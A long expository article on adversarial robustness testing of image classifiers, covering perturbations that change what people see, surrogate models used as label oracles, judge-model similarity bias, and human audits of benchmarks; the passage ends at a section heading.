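A classifier can become robust by discarding things that people see. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one that first turns every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most small changes disappear at this step, so the classifier resists them. But a grey stroke with a value of 0.4 on a black background disappears too. If such strokes turn a 1 into a 4, people read a 4, but this step turns the image back into the original 1 before the network processes it.

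### Why no single limit prevents both failures

Replacing the bird in the goldfinch photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise at a distance of 30 leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. If a robustness test has a distance limit below 30, the classifier can get the noisy picture wrong without losing any points. If the limit is 19 or more, a perfect score requires the answer "goldfinch" for the pineapple. Limits from 19 up to 30 have both problems.

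A low limit allows a classifier to be oversensitive to larger harmless changes, while a high limit requires it to keep the same label even when a change makes that label wrong. Choosing a separate limit for each photograph wouldn't help, because the pineapple and the noise both alter the same photograph. The problem arises whenever some harmless change to a photograph is larger than some change that alters its correct label.

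Adversarial training has the same problem. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 images were from the point at which a network's label changes, and found that adversarial training increases this distance. A greater distance is better in directions where people would keep their label, but worse where people would change theirs before the network does. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, a frog looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, but standard adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". All four training methods they compared produced networks that were less accurate on unaltered images when the training limit rose from 8/255 to 16/255. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. Training labels that contradict what people see may explain only part of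 this drop, since larger perturbations are also harder to resist when the label is right.

### Would a better distance help?

A single limit would work if the distance matched human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image x₁ with the same label and every image x₂ with a different one,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier by showing that each can be built from the other. With an aligned distance, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour classifies every image correctly. This requires only one labelled image per class, or ten for CIFAR-10. With a perfect classifier, the distance between two images can be defined as 0 if they receive the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned because any two images of the same class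 are closer than any two of different classes.

An imperfect distance measure may still improve on raw pixel change, even though the proof rules out a shortcut to a perfect one. Addepalli and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares images by the activity they cause inside a neural network. LPIPS failed to separate perturbations that change the human label from those that don't when it used an ordinary network, but with an adversarially trained network it separated them well enough to be useful in training.

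### Handwritten digits that people relabelled

To measure how often the premise fails, Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes to MNIST digits that would make people read a different number. Their program shifts, turns and resizes training images of other digits to find the closest match to the original digit. If the closest match to an 8 is a 3, it changes the 8 towards the 3. One version of the program changes as few pixels as possible, on average 26 of the 784 in the images where it succeeded. Another can change every pixel, but each by no more than a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

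Forty people then each classified 100 digits, 50 of which were unaltered. The table gives the share of digits for which at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label.

| Digits | Relabelled by people |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Few pixels changed | 55% |
| Limit of 0.3, altered by the program | 21% |
| Limit of 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| Limit of 0.4, altered by the program | 37% |
| Limit of 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

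(For the set with few pixels changed, the study also counts 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without agreement. With the 55, that makes 107 digits out of 100, so at least one figure is wrong.)

The researchers were trying to change what people read, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary attack does so by accident. But they show that the premise is false at MNIST's standard limit of 0.3. The hand-altered digits also suggest that the program missed many possible changes at 0.4.

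Robust classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on the relabelled digits. Under ordinary attacks with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network kept the source label on none of the digits, while an adversarially trained one kept it on 92%. On the digits that people had relabelled at the same limit, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and the adversarially trained one never did. These last percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 digits, where each digit would change the score by almost five percentage points. Some of the result also follows by definition, because a classifier that never changes its answer within the limit can't match people when they change theirs. Even networks trained with a limit below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, which is less obvious.

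The clearest case is the classifier with mathematically proven robustness, which agreed with people on only 63% of the 100 digits that the program altered (the study's introduction gives 60%). The proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 87% at a limit of 0.4, but only against the source labels. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people on 12%. It was probably not guessing, although Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% as no better than chance. People had agreed on a new label for 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a program that repeated the source labels would also have scored about 63% and 12%.

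Such a classifier can do well on ordinary digits because nothing in MNIST's training or test set resembles the altered ones. MNIST's digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so a network can rely on cues that no person would use. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it survives changes of up to 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues also shifted and rotated the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with high limits still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method had yet reduced excessive invariance while preserving resistance to ordinary attacks.

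### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

A perturbation can easily change a digit's correct label, because a few strokes turn one digit into another and MNIST's perturbation limit is large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined photographs at the much smaller limit of 8/255. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model of the time, which scored 73.71% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The model therefore failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

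Three members of the research team sorted all 2,629 attacked images into the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images, as a fourth judge. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the source label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

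For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most people gave the model's answer instead of the original label. The examples in the study have features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The benchmark counted the model's answers as failures, though they were arguably right. The other invalid images showed no clear object, so no answer could be correct.

Bartoldson and colleagues then recalculated the scores without the invalid images. The model was still right on 7,371 images, now out of 9,273, or 79.49%. For people, they took the average number of images that had fooled the model but that the three judges got right, about 1,675, and assumed that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the model got right.

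| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human performance than researchers had thought. This is true if researchers had been comparing networks with a perfect score, since the model is 26 points below a perfect score but 17 points below the human estimate. Removing the invalid images raises both the model's score and the human score by about six points, leaving the 17-point gap unchanged.

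The study also offers an explanation for a ceiling on robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues projected from more than 200 training runs that the accuracy of such models would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect training data. This is close to the human estimate, as one would expect if invalid images caused the ceiling. But the human estimate comes from attacks on a single model. Attacks on a better model might produce more or fewer invalid images, so the match could be a coincidence.

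### How far to trust the corrected score

All three human judges were on the team whose model was being tested, and they knew what the study was about. If they gave up too easily on difficult pictures, the model's corrected score would be too high. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz so others can check.

The rule for validity can err in either direction. One confident judge is enough to make an image valid, even if the other three all assign it a different label. Some images ruled invalid may also have been unclear before they were perturbed. The judges were right on about 64% of the attacked images, which the study describes as 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have missed more than one in ten of the originals, and the perturbation did not cause those errors.

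A larger gap in the evidence is that the study looked for invalid images only among those the model got wrong, where finding them could raise its score. Nobody showed people the 7,371 attacked images that the model got "right". Some of these may also have lost their source label, even though the model still gave it. This would be excessive invariance, but the benchmark would count it as success. If people had relabelled 200 of these images, for example, the model's accuracy on the same 9,273 images would fall from 79.49% to 77.3%.

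The human estimate also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack. AutoAttack computed the perturbations against the model, and people only looked at the resulting images. An attacker who could optimise images against a particular person would presumably cause more mistakes, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model, other researchers can't simply delete the same 727 images from their own tests. An image that becomes unclear in an attack on one model may stay clear in an attack on another.

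### What later researchers did

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides some further evidence that the premise fails at 8/255. Other researchers had reported breaking a defence that Fort helped to design. He found that their program attacked each image in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8/255 to each round separately, so the total change could reach 160/255. When Fort applied the limit to the total change, the defence resisted the attack better, and some of the attacks that still succeeded also changed what people saw. At a lecture, most of the audience classified an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain, as the model did. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so this shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

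The standard test has not changed much. *AutoAdvExBench* and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which both appeared after the CIFAR-10 study, keep the limit of 8/255. The second still defines the robust answer for every image within the limit as the original image's class. Keeping the same test makes new scores comparable with old ones, but it leaves the invalid images in.

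Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, are more optimistic about people. They argue that a classifier should be able to be both accurate and robust because people usually are, and they attribute the poor robustness of current models mainly to a lack of training data. They don't discuss the invalid images. The two positions are compatible if people are robust on most attacked images and the original label is no longer correct for the rest. More data could then close the 17-point gap between the model and people, but not the remaining few points between people and a perfect score.

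Another option is to check a perturbation with people before using it to judge models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for a perturbation that covers pictures with geometric masks. Six people classified 25 altered images at each level of difficulty, with ten classes and no time limit, and were right more than 93% of the time at every level. Models often did much worse, starting at the easy level. The sample is small, but it directly supports using the source labels for these altered images, which a pixel limit alone can't do.

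### Images from automatic test generators

Software engineers have the same problem with test generators, programs that search for images a classifier gets wrong. Many of these programs don't strictly limit how much the pixels can change, and they treat the original label as still correct. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked five generators with 220 people on Mechanical Turk. Each generator started from images of the digit 5, either handwritten or from photographs of house numbers, and made 100 images of each kind that a classifier no longer labelled "5". Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if they disagreed about whether it showed a digit.

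In the table, "recognisable" is the share of images in which people saw any digit, and "still a 5" is the share of those recognisable images that kept their source label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten: recognisable | Still a 5 | House numbers: recognisable | Still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
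| Sinvad | Numbers fed to an image generator | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Activity inside an image generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

A clear image can still be an invalid test if its correct label has changed. Most of Sinvad's house-number images looked real, but few still showed a 5. The two judges agreed on 74 of its 100 images. They found 67 of those recognisable but saw a 5 in only about six. A developer who counted all 100 as failures would greatly overestimate the classifier's errors.

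Dunn and colleagues, who developed Feature Perturbations, had reported that about 80% of their tests kept their label. In this study, only 54% and 46% of the method's tests on digits did, compared with 100% on ImageNet photographs of pizza. The pizza figure is based on only 20 images, and all the results come from one starting class per image collection. For house numbers, the researchers also discarded about a quarter of the images because the judges disagreed, and those were probably among the least clear.

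Newer image generators may do better. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three types with the help of 364 people. One type, the diffusion model, builds a picture by gradually removing noise. On the harder collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were recognisable and kept their label.

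The problem gets worse as classifiers improve. A generator keeps only images that change the classifier's output, and if the classifier recognizes digits accurately, one of the easiest ways to change its output from "5" is to turn the image into a different digit. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella had found that generated failures were more likely to be invalid for a good classifier than for a poor one. Developers therefore can't reuse an older model's rate of invalid images when they test its successor, and have to show people a new sample.

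## Can other models stand in for human judges?

Test generators produce different images for every classifier, so people have to check a new sample each time. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes a test in which human labellers confirmed that each generated image showed its intended class, and then that the perturbed version still did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, use a surrogate oracle for these checks instead of people.

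Zhang and colleagues argue that small or tightly defined perturbations preserve an image's label but add little variety to a test, while large ones may change what the picture shows. Testers could collect new photographs and have people label them, but this is expensive. Once such a collection is public, researchers also tend to settle on whichever methods do well on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a program make large changes to a picture and use a pretrained model to check that it still shows the same thing.

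### How the method works

The program needs a labelled photograph, the classifier under test, an image generator and a surrogate. The generator in the main experiments, VQGAN, rebuilds a picture from a compressed code, and adjusting the code mostly changes colours and textures. The surrogate is CLIP, which picks the class whose description, such as "an image of goldfinch", best fits the picture. For a goldfinch photograph, the steps are:

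1. The generator alters the picture slightly, in whatever way makes the tested classifier less likely to answer "goldfinch".
2. The surrogate labels the result. If it still answers "goldfinch", the program keeps this version and alters it further.
3. The program stops when the surrogate gives another label, or after 50 rounds, and goes back to the last version that the surrogate accepted.
4. The tested classifier labels that version and passes if it answers "goldfinch".

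If the surrogate rejects even the first altered version, the program uses the original photograph. An appendix describes a more robust surrogate that takes a majority vote among CLIP, CoCa (another image-and-text model) and a ConvNeXt trained to resist attacks.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images divided by its accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 got 33.15% of the altered ImageNet images right and 76.26% of the originals, so its score is 33.15 / 76.26, or 43.47%. For Swin, a vision transformer, it is 56.95 / 81.67, or 69.73%.

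The method can expose improvements that apply to only one benchmark. Two training techniques together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 52.6% but left its score under this method almost unchanged, at 43.52%. The choice of generator made little difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of ResNet-50 and six robust versions of it with four other generators, and the same version came first every time. All of these tests relied on a model to decide which images were valid.

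### Problems with the score

The surrogate is right on every altered image in the test, because the program discards the others. Zhang and colleagues read the low scores as evidence of a large gap between ordinary classifiers and CLIP, and suggest that CLIP's more varied training data may explain it. But the method would show a gap whichever model was the surrogate. If ResNet-50 were the surrogate and the program searched for CLIP's mistakes, ResNet-50 would be right on all the images and CLIP on only some.

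Each classifier also gets its own images, so a higher score may mean only that its images were easier. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and hope to solve it by comparing every classifier with the surrogate. But dividing by clean accuracy doesn't make two sets of images equally hard. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one each labelled the images made for both:

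| Images made to fool | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 95.96% | 57.79% |
| The adversarially trained network | 66.18% | 62.41% |

The adversarially trained network leads the ordinary network by 38 points on the ordinary network's images and by 4 points on its own. When each network is scored on its own images, as intended, the lead is 8 points.

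To show that the score is reliable, Zhang and colleagues tested nine networks on a single set of images and found that the score closely followed accuracy on those images. This is almost guaranteed, because the score is that accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and clean accuracy ranged only from 91% to 95%. It would be more informative to check whether networks rank the same on shared images as on their own. Small differences in score mean little, since what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network scores 54.17% in one part of the study and 57.82% in another.

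Dividing by clean accuracy can also put the worse classifier ahead. Suppose classifier A gets 80% of the original images and 48% of the altered ones right, while B gets 60% and 39%. A scores 60% and B scores 65%, although A is more accurate on both sets. Zhang and colleagues got such a result, by a tiny margin, when they varied the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of an image to one another) in Swin. The version with the most heads had the highest score, 69.97%, compared with 69.73% for the version in the main test. But the version with the most heads was slightly less accurate on the originals, and multiplying each score by clean accuracy shows that it also got fewer of the altered images right, 56.7% compared with 56.9%.

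The surrogate's weaknesses also affect the score. In a test with nine categories and large alterations at each step, CLIP accepted only 48% of the altered primates, compared with 95% of the dogs. The tested ResNet-18 then scored 62% on primates and 18% on dogs. With steps a hundred times smaller, CLIP accepted an altered version of every image. The score for primates fell to 27%, while the score for dogs stayed at 18%. ResNet-18's first score on primates was high mainly because CLIP had failed to recognise the harder altered images, which left only the easy ones in the test.

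(Zhang and colleagues report 100% acceptance with small steps on every dataset. This is surprising for the full ImageNet, where none of the classifiers they tested recognised more than 82.4% of the unaltered photographs. The figure may leave out photographs that the surrogate got wrong from the start.)

A surrogate can also accept a picture to which people would no longer give the source label. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment in which people judged the generated pictures, and they acknowledge that some look unnatural. In one example, a fish's skin and head have come to resemble a chicken's. People may still call it a fish, but if they don't, the test may penalise a classifier for a sensible answer.

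### Mistakes that the surrogate and the classifier share

Zhang and colleagues defend CLIP with a proof that models trained on many datasets give steadier estimates than a model trained on one. The proof assumes that the datasets' biases are independent and average out to zero. Biases found across the whole web don't average out. Zhang and colleagues say CLIP has trouble with primates, and they blame the web's uneven mix of pictures.

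A majority vote depends on a similar assumption, that the surrogates make different mistakes. Suppose each of three surrogates mislabels 10% of images. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of images, so voting removes most of the errors. If all three mislabel the same images, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

It also matters whether the surrogate fails on the same images as the tested classifier. Suppose people still see a goldfinch in each of 100 altered photographs. The classifier gets 40 of them wrong, so its true failure rate is 40%. The surrogate wrongly rejects 20, so the tester sees only the other 80.

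| Where the surrogate's 20 mistakes fall | Classifier's failures among the 80 kept | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 32 | 40% |
| All on images the classifier gets wrong | 20 | 25% |
| All on images the classifier gets right | 40 | 50% |

In the middle row, the test misses half of the classifier's failures because the surrogate has the same weakness. A shared weakness also hides the opposite mistake. If a pineapple has replaced the bird and both models still output "goldfinch", the classifier passes the test.

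Standard image networks tend to fail on the same images, and their errors are less consistent with CLIP's. CLIP is therefore a better surrogate for human judges than another standard network when testing these networks, but a worse one when testing models that resemble CLIP.

The most direct evidence that similarity biases a model's judgements comes from language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 39 language models answer 8,707 exam questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Nine models then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure extends error consistency by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers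 as a disagreement.

Model judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models resemble one another and deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama had scored 51%.

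Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If image models follow the same pattern, a stronger surrogate will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will match those of a strong classifier under test. The evidence is only correlational, and nobody in the study made a judge less similar to a model to see whether the judge's scores changed.

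### Do newer models give the answers people give?

A surrogate needs to give the labels that people would, even if it doesn't work like human vision. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models, many of them much newer than CLIP, with published human data. One task was to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. Ten people had judged every silhouette, so Athreya and Malladi could check how often a model gave the most common human answer. Matching that answer is close to what a surrogate oracle has to do. The table shows a selection of the models.

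| Observer | Accuracy | Gives the most common human answer | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | – | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 73.8% | 0.45 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 75.0% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 86.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 81.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 68.8% | 0.33 |

GPT-5.4 Pro matched people best, but it still differed from the human majority on about one silhouette in seven. That figure excludes six of the 80 silhouettes, for which it gave no usable answer. The version of CLIP that Zhang and colleagues used as their surrogate differed from the majority on about one in four, though Athreya and Malladi obtained its labels in a different way.

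Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6 but gave the common human answer less often, so a tester can't assume that a newer version will be a better stand-in for people. With only 80 images, the agreement figures have margins of error of up to 11 points, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

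A model that matches people on one task may not match them on another. Asked to pick the odd one out of three colours, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 54% of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 77%. Always choosing the same position would have scored 35%. With three objects, the best model reached 56%, but when people were asked again, they made the usual human choice about 86% of the time. Athreya and Malladi therefore warn against using these models as drop-in replacements for human viewers.

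Some testers need to know how much a picture's appearance has changed, as well as what it shows. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, tested whether models could make such judgements. They used 70 images, made by processing ten scenes in seven ways. In an earlier experiment, 20 people in a dark room had compared pairs of these images on a calibrated screen, choosing the one with more contrast, the more colourful one and the one they preferred. The researchers gave six models the same comparisons, three times for each pair, which produced 3,780 assessments. They then ranked the seven kinds of processing by the models' choices and by people's, and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order.

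| Model | Contrast choices that changed between runs | Correlation with people: contrast | Correlation with people: colourfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grok-4.1 | 6.7% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 17.8% | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

For overall preference, GPT-5.2 agreed most closely with people, with a correlation of 0.86, while the other models scored between about 0.54 and 0.64. No model did well on all three questions. Each correlation is based on only seven ranks, so even 0.75 could be due to chance.

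A model can answer consistently without answering as people would. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave the same answer when a question about contrast was repeated, yet its ranking was only moderately similar to people's. Adding more models may not help, because the majority vote depends heavily on which models are included. Grok-4.1 and InternVL-3.5 disagreed on 65% of the preference choices, more than the 50% expected by chance. Mehmood and colleagues consider the models useful for quick screening but not as a substitute for experiments with people.

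### Having people audit a sample

A tester can still save most of the human work by having a surrogate model screen every image and asking people to check a sample. Nobody can assume in advance whether the surrogate's mistakes will make the result too high or too low. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often a model described things that weren't in its image. Two model judges put the rate at 39% and 49%, while people who hadn't seen their verdicts put it at 24.6%.

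In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the models instead found too few problems. Three of the researchers checked 127 test questions that a model had got wrong, and their majority called 15.7% of them ambiguous or badly labelled. GPT-5.4 flagged 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 10.5%. Claude's verdicts matched the human majority on 84.3% of the questions, but a judge that never flagged any would have matched it just as often. An audit should therefore measure how many invalid images a surrogate catches, as well as how often it agrees with people.

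Suppose a surrogate has accepted 10,000 altered images, and the tested classifier gives the source label for 6,000 of them, so its apparent failure rate is 40%. The tester draws 200 images at random from the passes and 200 from the failures, and asks five people about each without showing them either model's output.

| Classifier's result | Images | Audited images that still show the source label | Estimated valid images |
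|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6,000 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 5,700 |
| Failure | 4,000 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 3,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 8,900 |

The surrogate wrongly accepted about 1,100 images, or 11%. The classifier failed on 3,200 of the 8,900 valid images, or 36%, with a margin of error of about two points. The audit takes 2,000 human answers, while checking every image would take 50,000. For the invalid images, people's new labels show whether the classifier was right to change its answer. The tester also needs to audit some of the rejected images, because a sample of accepted ones wouldn't reveal a problem like CLIP's with primates.

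If the surrogate has judged every image, its verdicts can be combined with the audit to estimate how many images are invalid. Let q be the share of all images that the surrogate rejects. The audit gives the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of invalid images it rejects, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of valid images it rejects. If v is the unknown share of invalid images, then q = TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v), and so

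v = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many photographs in existing benchmarks have wrong labels. In one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, two models together caught 65% of the wrong labels and flagged no correct ones. The formula gives an estimate that 47% of the labels in that part were wrong, which implies that the models flagged only about 31% of all the labels there.

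The formula needs a reasonably good surrogate. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the models flagged 7% of the wrong labels and 1% of the correct ones. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, 0.06, so an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by about 17 points. With a surrogate this weak, the tester is better off relying on the human sample alone.

The people in the audit make mistakes too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures its annotator's error rate on control images whose correct labels are known, and adjusts its results for that rate. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of relabelling ImageNet, found that a model alone labelled images better than crowd workers with little training, and that people working with a model did better than either. It also warns that judging labels by agreement among models could build the models' shared biases into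 the benchmark.

Models can help an audit by identifying images to recheck. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a recheck of nearly 3,000 difficult ImageNet photographs, in which annotators saw GPT-4o's labels among several anonymous suggestions. They accepted GPT-4o's label for about half of the photographs, either alone or alongside the existing one. Hiding the source of a suggestion keeps annotators from deferring to a particular model, but the suggestion may still influence what they see in an unclear picture. A tester can avoid this by recording the annotators' answers first and showing them the model's label only where it differs from theirs.

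## What can human judgement settle when models recognise more than people do?

Suppose a tester blurs a goldfinch photograph so heavily that people can only guess among 16 categories, while a model still answers "bird". The model is right according to the source label, but the human oracle returns "unlabelable", so it can't be used to judge the model's answer. Testers will probably meet this case more often, since the best models already outscore people on some of LAION-C's distortions.

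ImageNet's source labels and the human oracle both record human judgements, but the labels come from people who saw the clear photograph, and the oracle's answers come from people who saw the blurred version. The tester has to decide whether to trust the judgement made from the clear photograph or to ask what can be judged from the blurred version.

### The bird and the smear

The case for the source label is that blurring a photograph doesn't change which animal was in front of the camera. If 300 photographs are too blurred for people to recognise, a person guessing among 16 categories gets about 19 right. A model that gets 150 right must be using something in the pixels, even if nobody can see how. If testers leave these photographs out, they can't find out whether a model recognises more than people do.

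On a single photograph, though, a lucky guess can match the source label, because a yellow smear might be either a lemon or a goldfinch.

Xu, Luo and colleagues, who arranged distortions by how hard people find them, excluded the 11 of 65 conditions in which people performed at chance. This makes sense for comparing mistakes, because blind guesses have no pattern for a model to match. But they also conclude that these images contain no meaningful information about the category, which doesn't follow, because people's failure shows only that people can't use whatever information is left. In their retraining experiment, Li and colleagues found a lot of usable information in images that were very hard for people.

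Whether the source label or human judgement is the right standard depends on the task. A system that watches for birds near a runway should report every bird, even one a person couldn't see in the same image, so it should be judged against the source label. Human judgement is the right standard for a program that checks whether drivers can read a faded road sign, because the program should answer "no" if they can't, even if it can easily read the sign itself.

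If the task is to report what is in the world, the tester can deal with lucky guesses by scoring probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to "bird" for many different smears. If about 60% of the originals show birds, that probability is well calibrated. The tester can check this against the source labels without asking anyone to interpret a smear.

### A benchmark with two purposes

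Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) found that many recent models recognise objects in noisy images better than people do. They presented the work, *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, at the Vision Sciences Society meeting. The noise varied in coarseness, a method earlier studies had used to find out which level of detail viewers rely on. Those studies found that people used a narrow band of detail, one octave wide, while networks used a wider and less stable one. Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues credit the recent models' performance to varied training images, the information about meaning in large datasets, and larger model size.

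Researchers used such tests to measure how well a model recognises objects and how closely it resembles human vision. While models trailed people, a higher score seemed to show progress on both. Once a model is ahead, a higher score takes it further from human performance. Darvishi Bayazi and colleagues therefore want separate datasets, based on vision science, to measure how closely models match people. They also suggest that the stronger models could assist people in difficult conditions.

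Li and colleagues go further and say that better performance now indicates a less human-like model, but their data don't quite support this. Error consistency between people and models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on other images, which suggests only that models haven't become more human-like.

### Better vision or a cue people would reject?

A model can outscore people without being better at identifying the object itself. Li and colleagues suspect that models use background pixels on some of LAION-C's distortions, but did not test which cues the models use.

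Backgrounds can reveal a lot about which object a photograph contains. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) blacked out a box around the object in each ImageNet photograph and trained a network on what remained. Choosing among 127 categories, the network named the hidden object 41.7% of the time, compared with 18.4% for people. When shown only the contents of the box, people were correct 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a network.

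The comparison favours the network, which had trained on 289,000 blacked-out photographs. The shape of the box may also have revealed what some objects were. Even so, a network can clearly learn to name objects that have been blacked out. The task gets easier with fewer classes, since the same method scored only 14.4% with 1,000. LAION-C has 16 classes, so background alone could account for a good part of a high score on it.

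Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture's pixels. Three networks still classified 92% to 95% of the pictures correctly, while four people averaged 19.2% on a sample of 100. The networks' scores exaggerate what they could recognise, because the researchers kept the pixels that best preserved each network's prediction, so the selection itself carried information about that prediction. A second network of the same design got only 25.8% right on pixels selected using the first. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem and scored 50% to 54%, about five times the rate for guessing.

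People use context too, so a cue isn't wrong just because it lies outside the object. Bamboo is a reasonable clue to a panda. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists had placed them next to lesions they already suspected. That cue would fail if dermatologists photographed every lesion with a ruler, or none. Bamboo can also mislead, but its connection with pandas exists outside the dataset.

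To find out what a high score rests on, a tester can edit the clear photographs before degrading them:

| Edit to the clear photograph | Model that recognises the bird | Model that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bird and fill the gap | Rarely answers "bird" | Still answers "bird" |
| Move the bird to a kitchen | Answers "bird" | Names a kitchen object |
| Put a teapot on the bird's branch | Answers "teapot" | Answers "bird" |

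Real models will fall somewhere in between. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made edits like these to ImageNet photographs and tested 35 models. When they pasted objects into other backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related. When they removed the object and filled the gap, six representative models, choosing among 1,000 classes, still named it 13.3% of the time. When the object was on a plain or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore relied mainly on the object, but its surroundings also helped. These pictures weren't blurred or covered, and a model may depend more on the background when the object is harder to see.

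Traces of the distortion can help a model only if they differ between categories. For example, they would differ if a program covered bird photographs with stickers cut from other bird photographs. To check, the tester can put the same stickers on a blank image. If the model labels the result "bird", it is using the stickers. The tester should also try distortions that the model wasn't trained on and photographs from a different source, since a cue like the rulers may exist in only one collection.

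If the model still recognises more than people do after these checks, it is reasonable to call that better vision, even if nobody can say which features the model uses.

### Bounding accuracy without true labels

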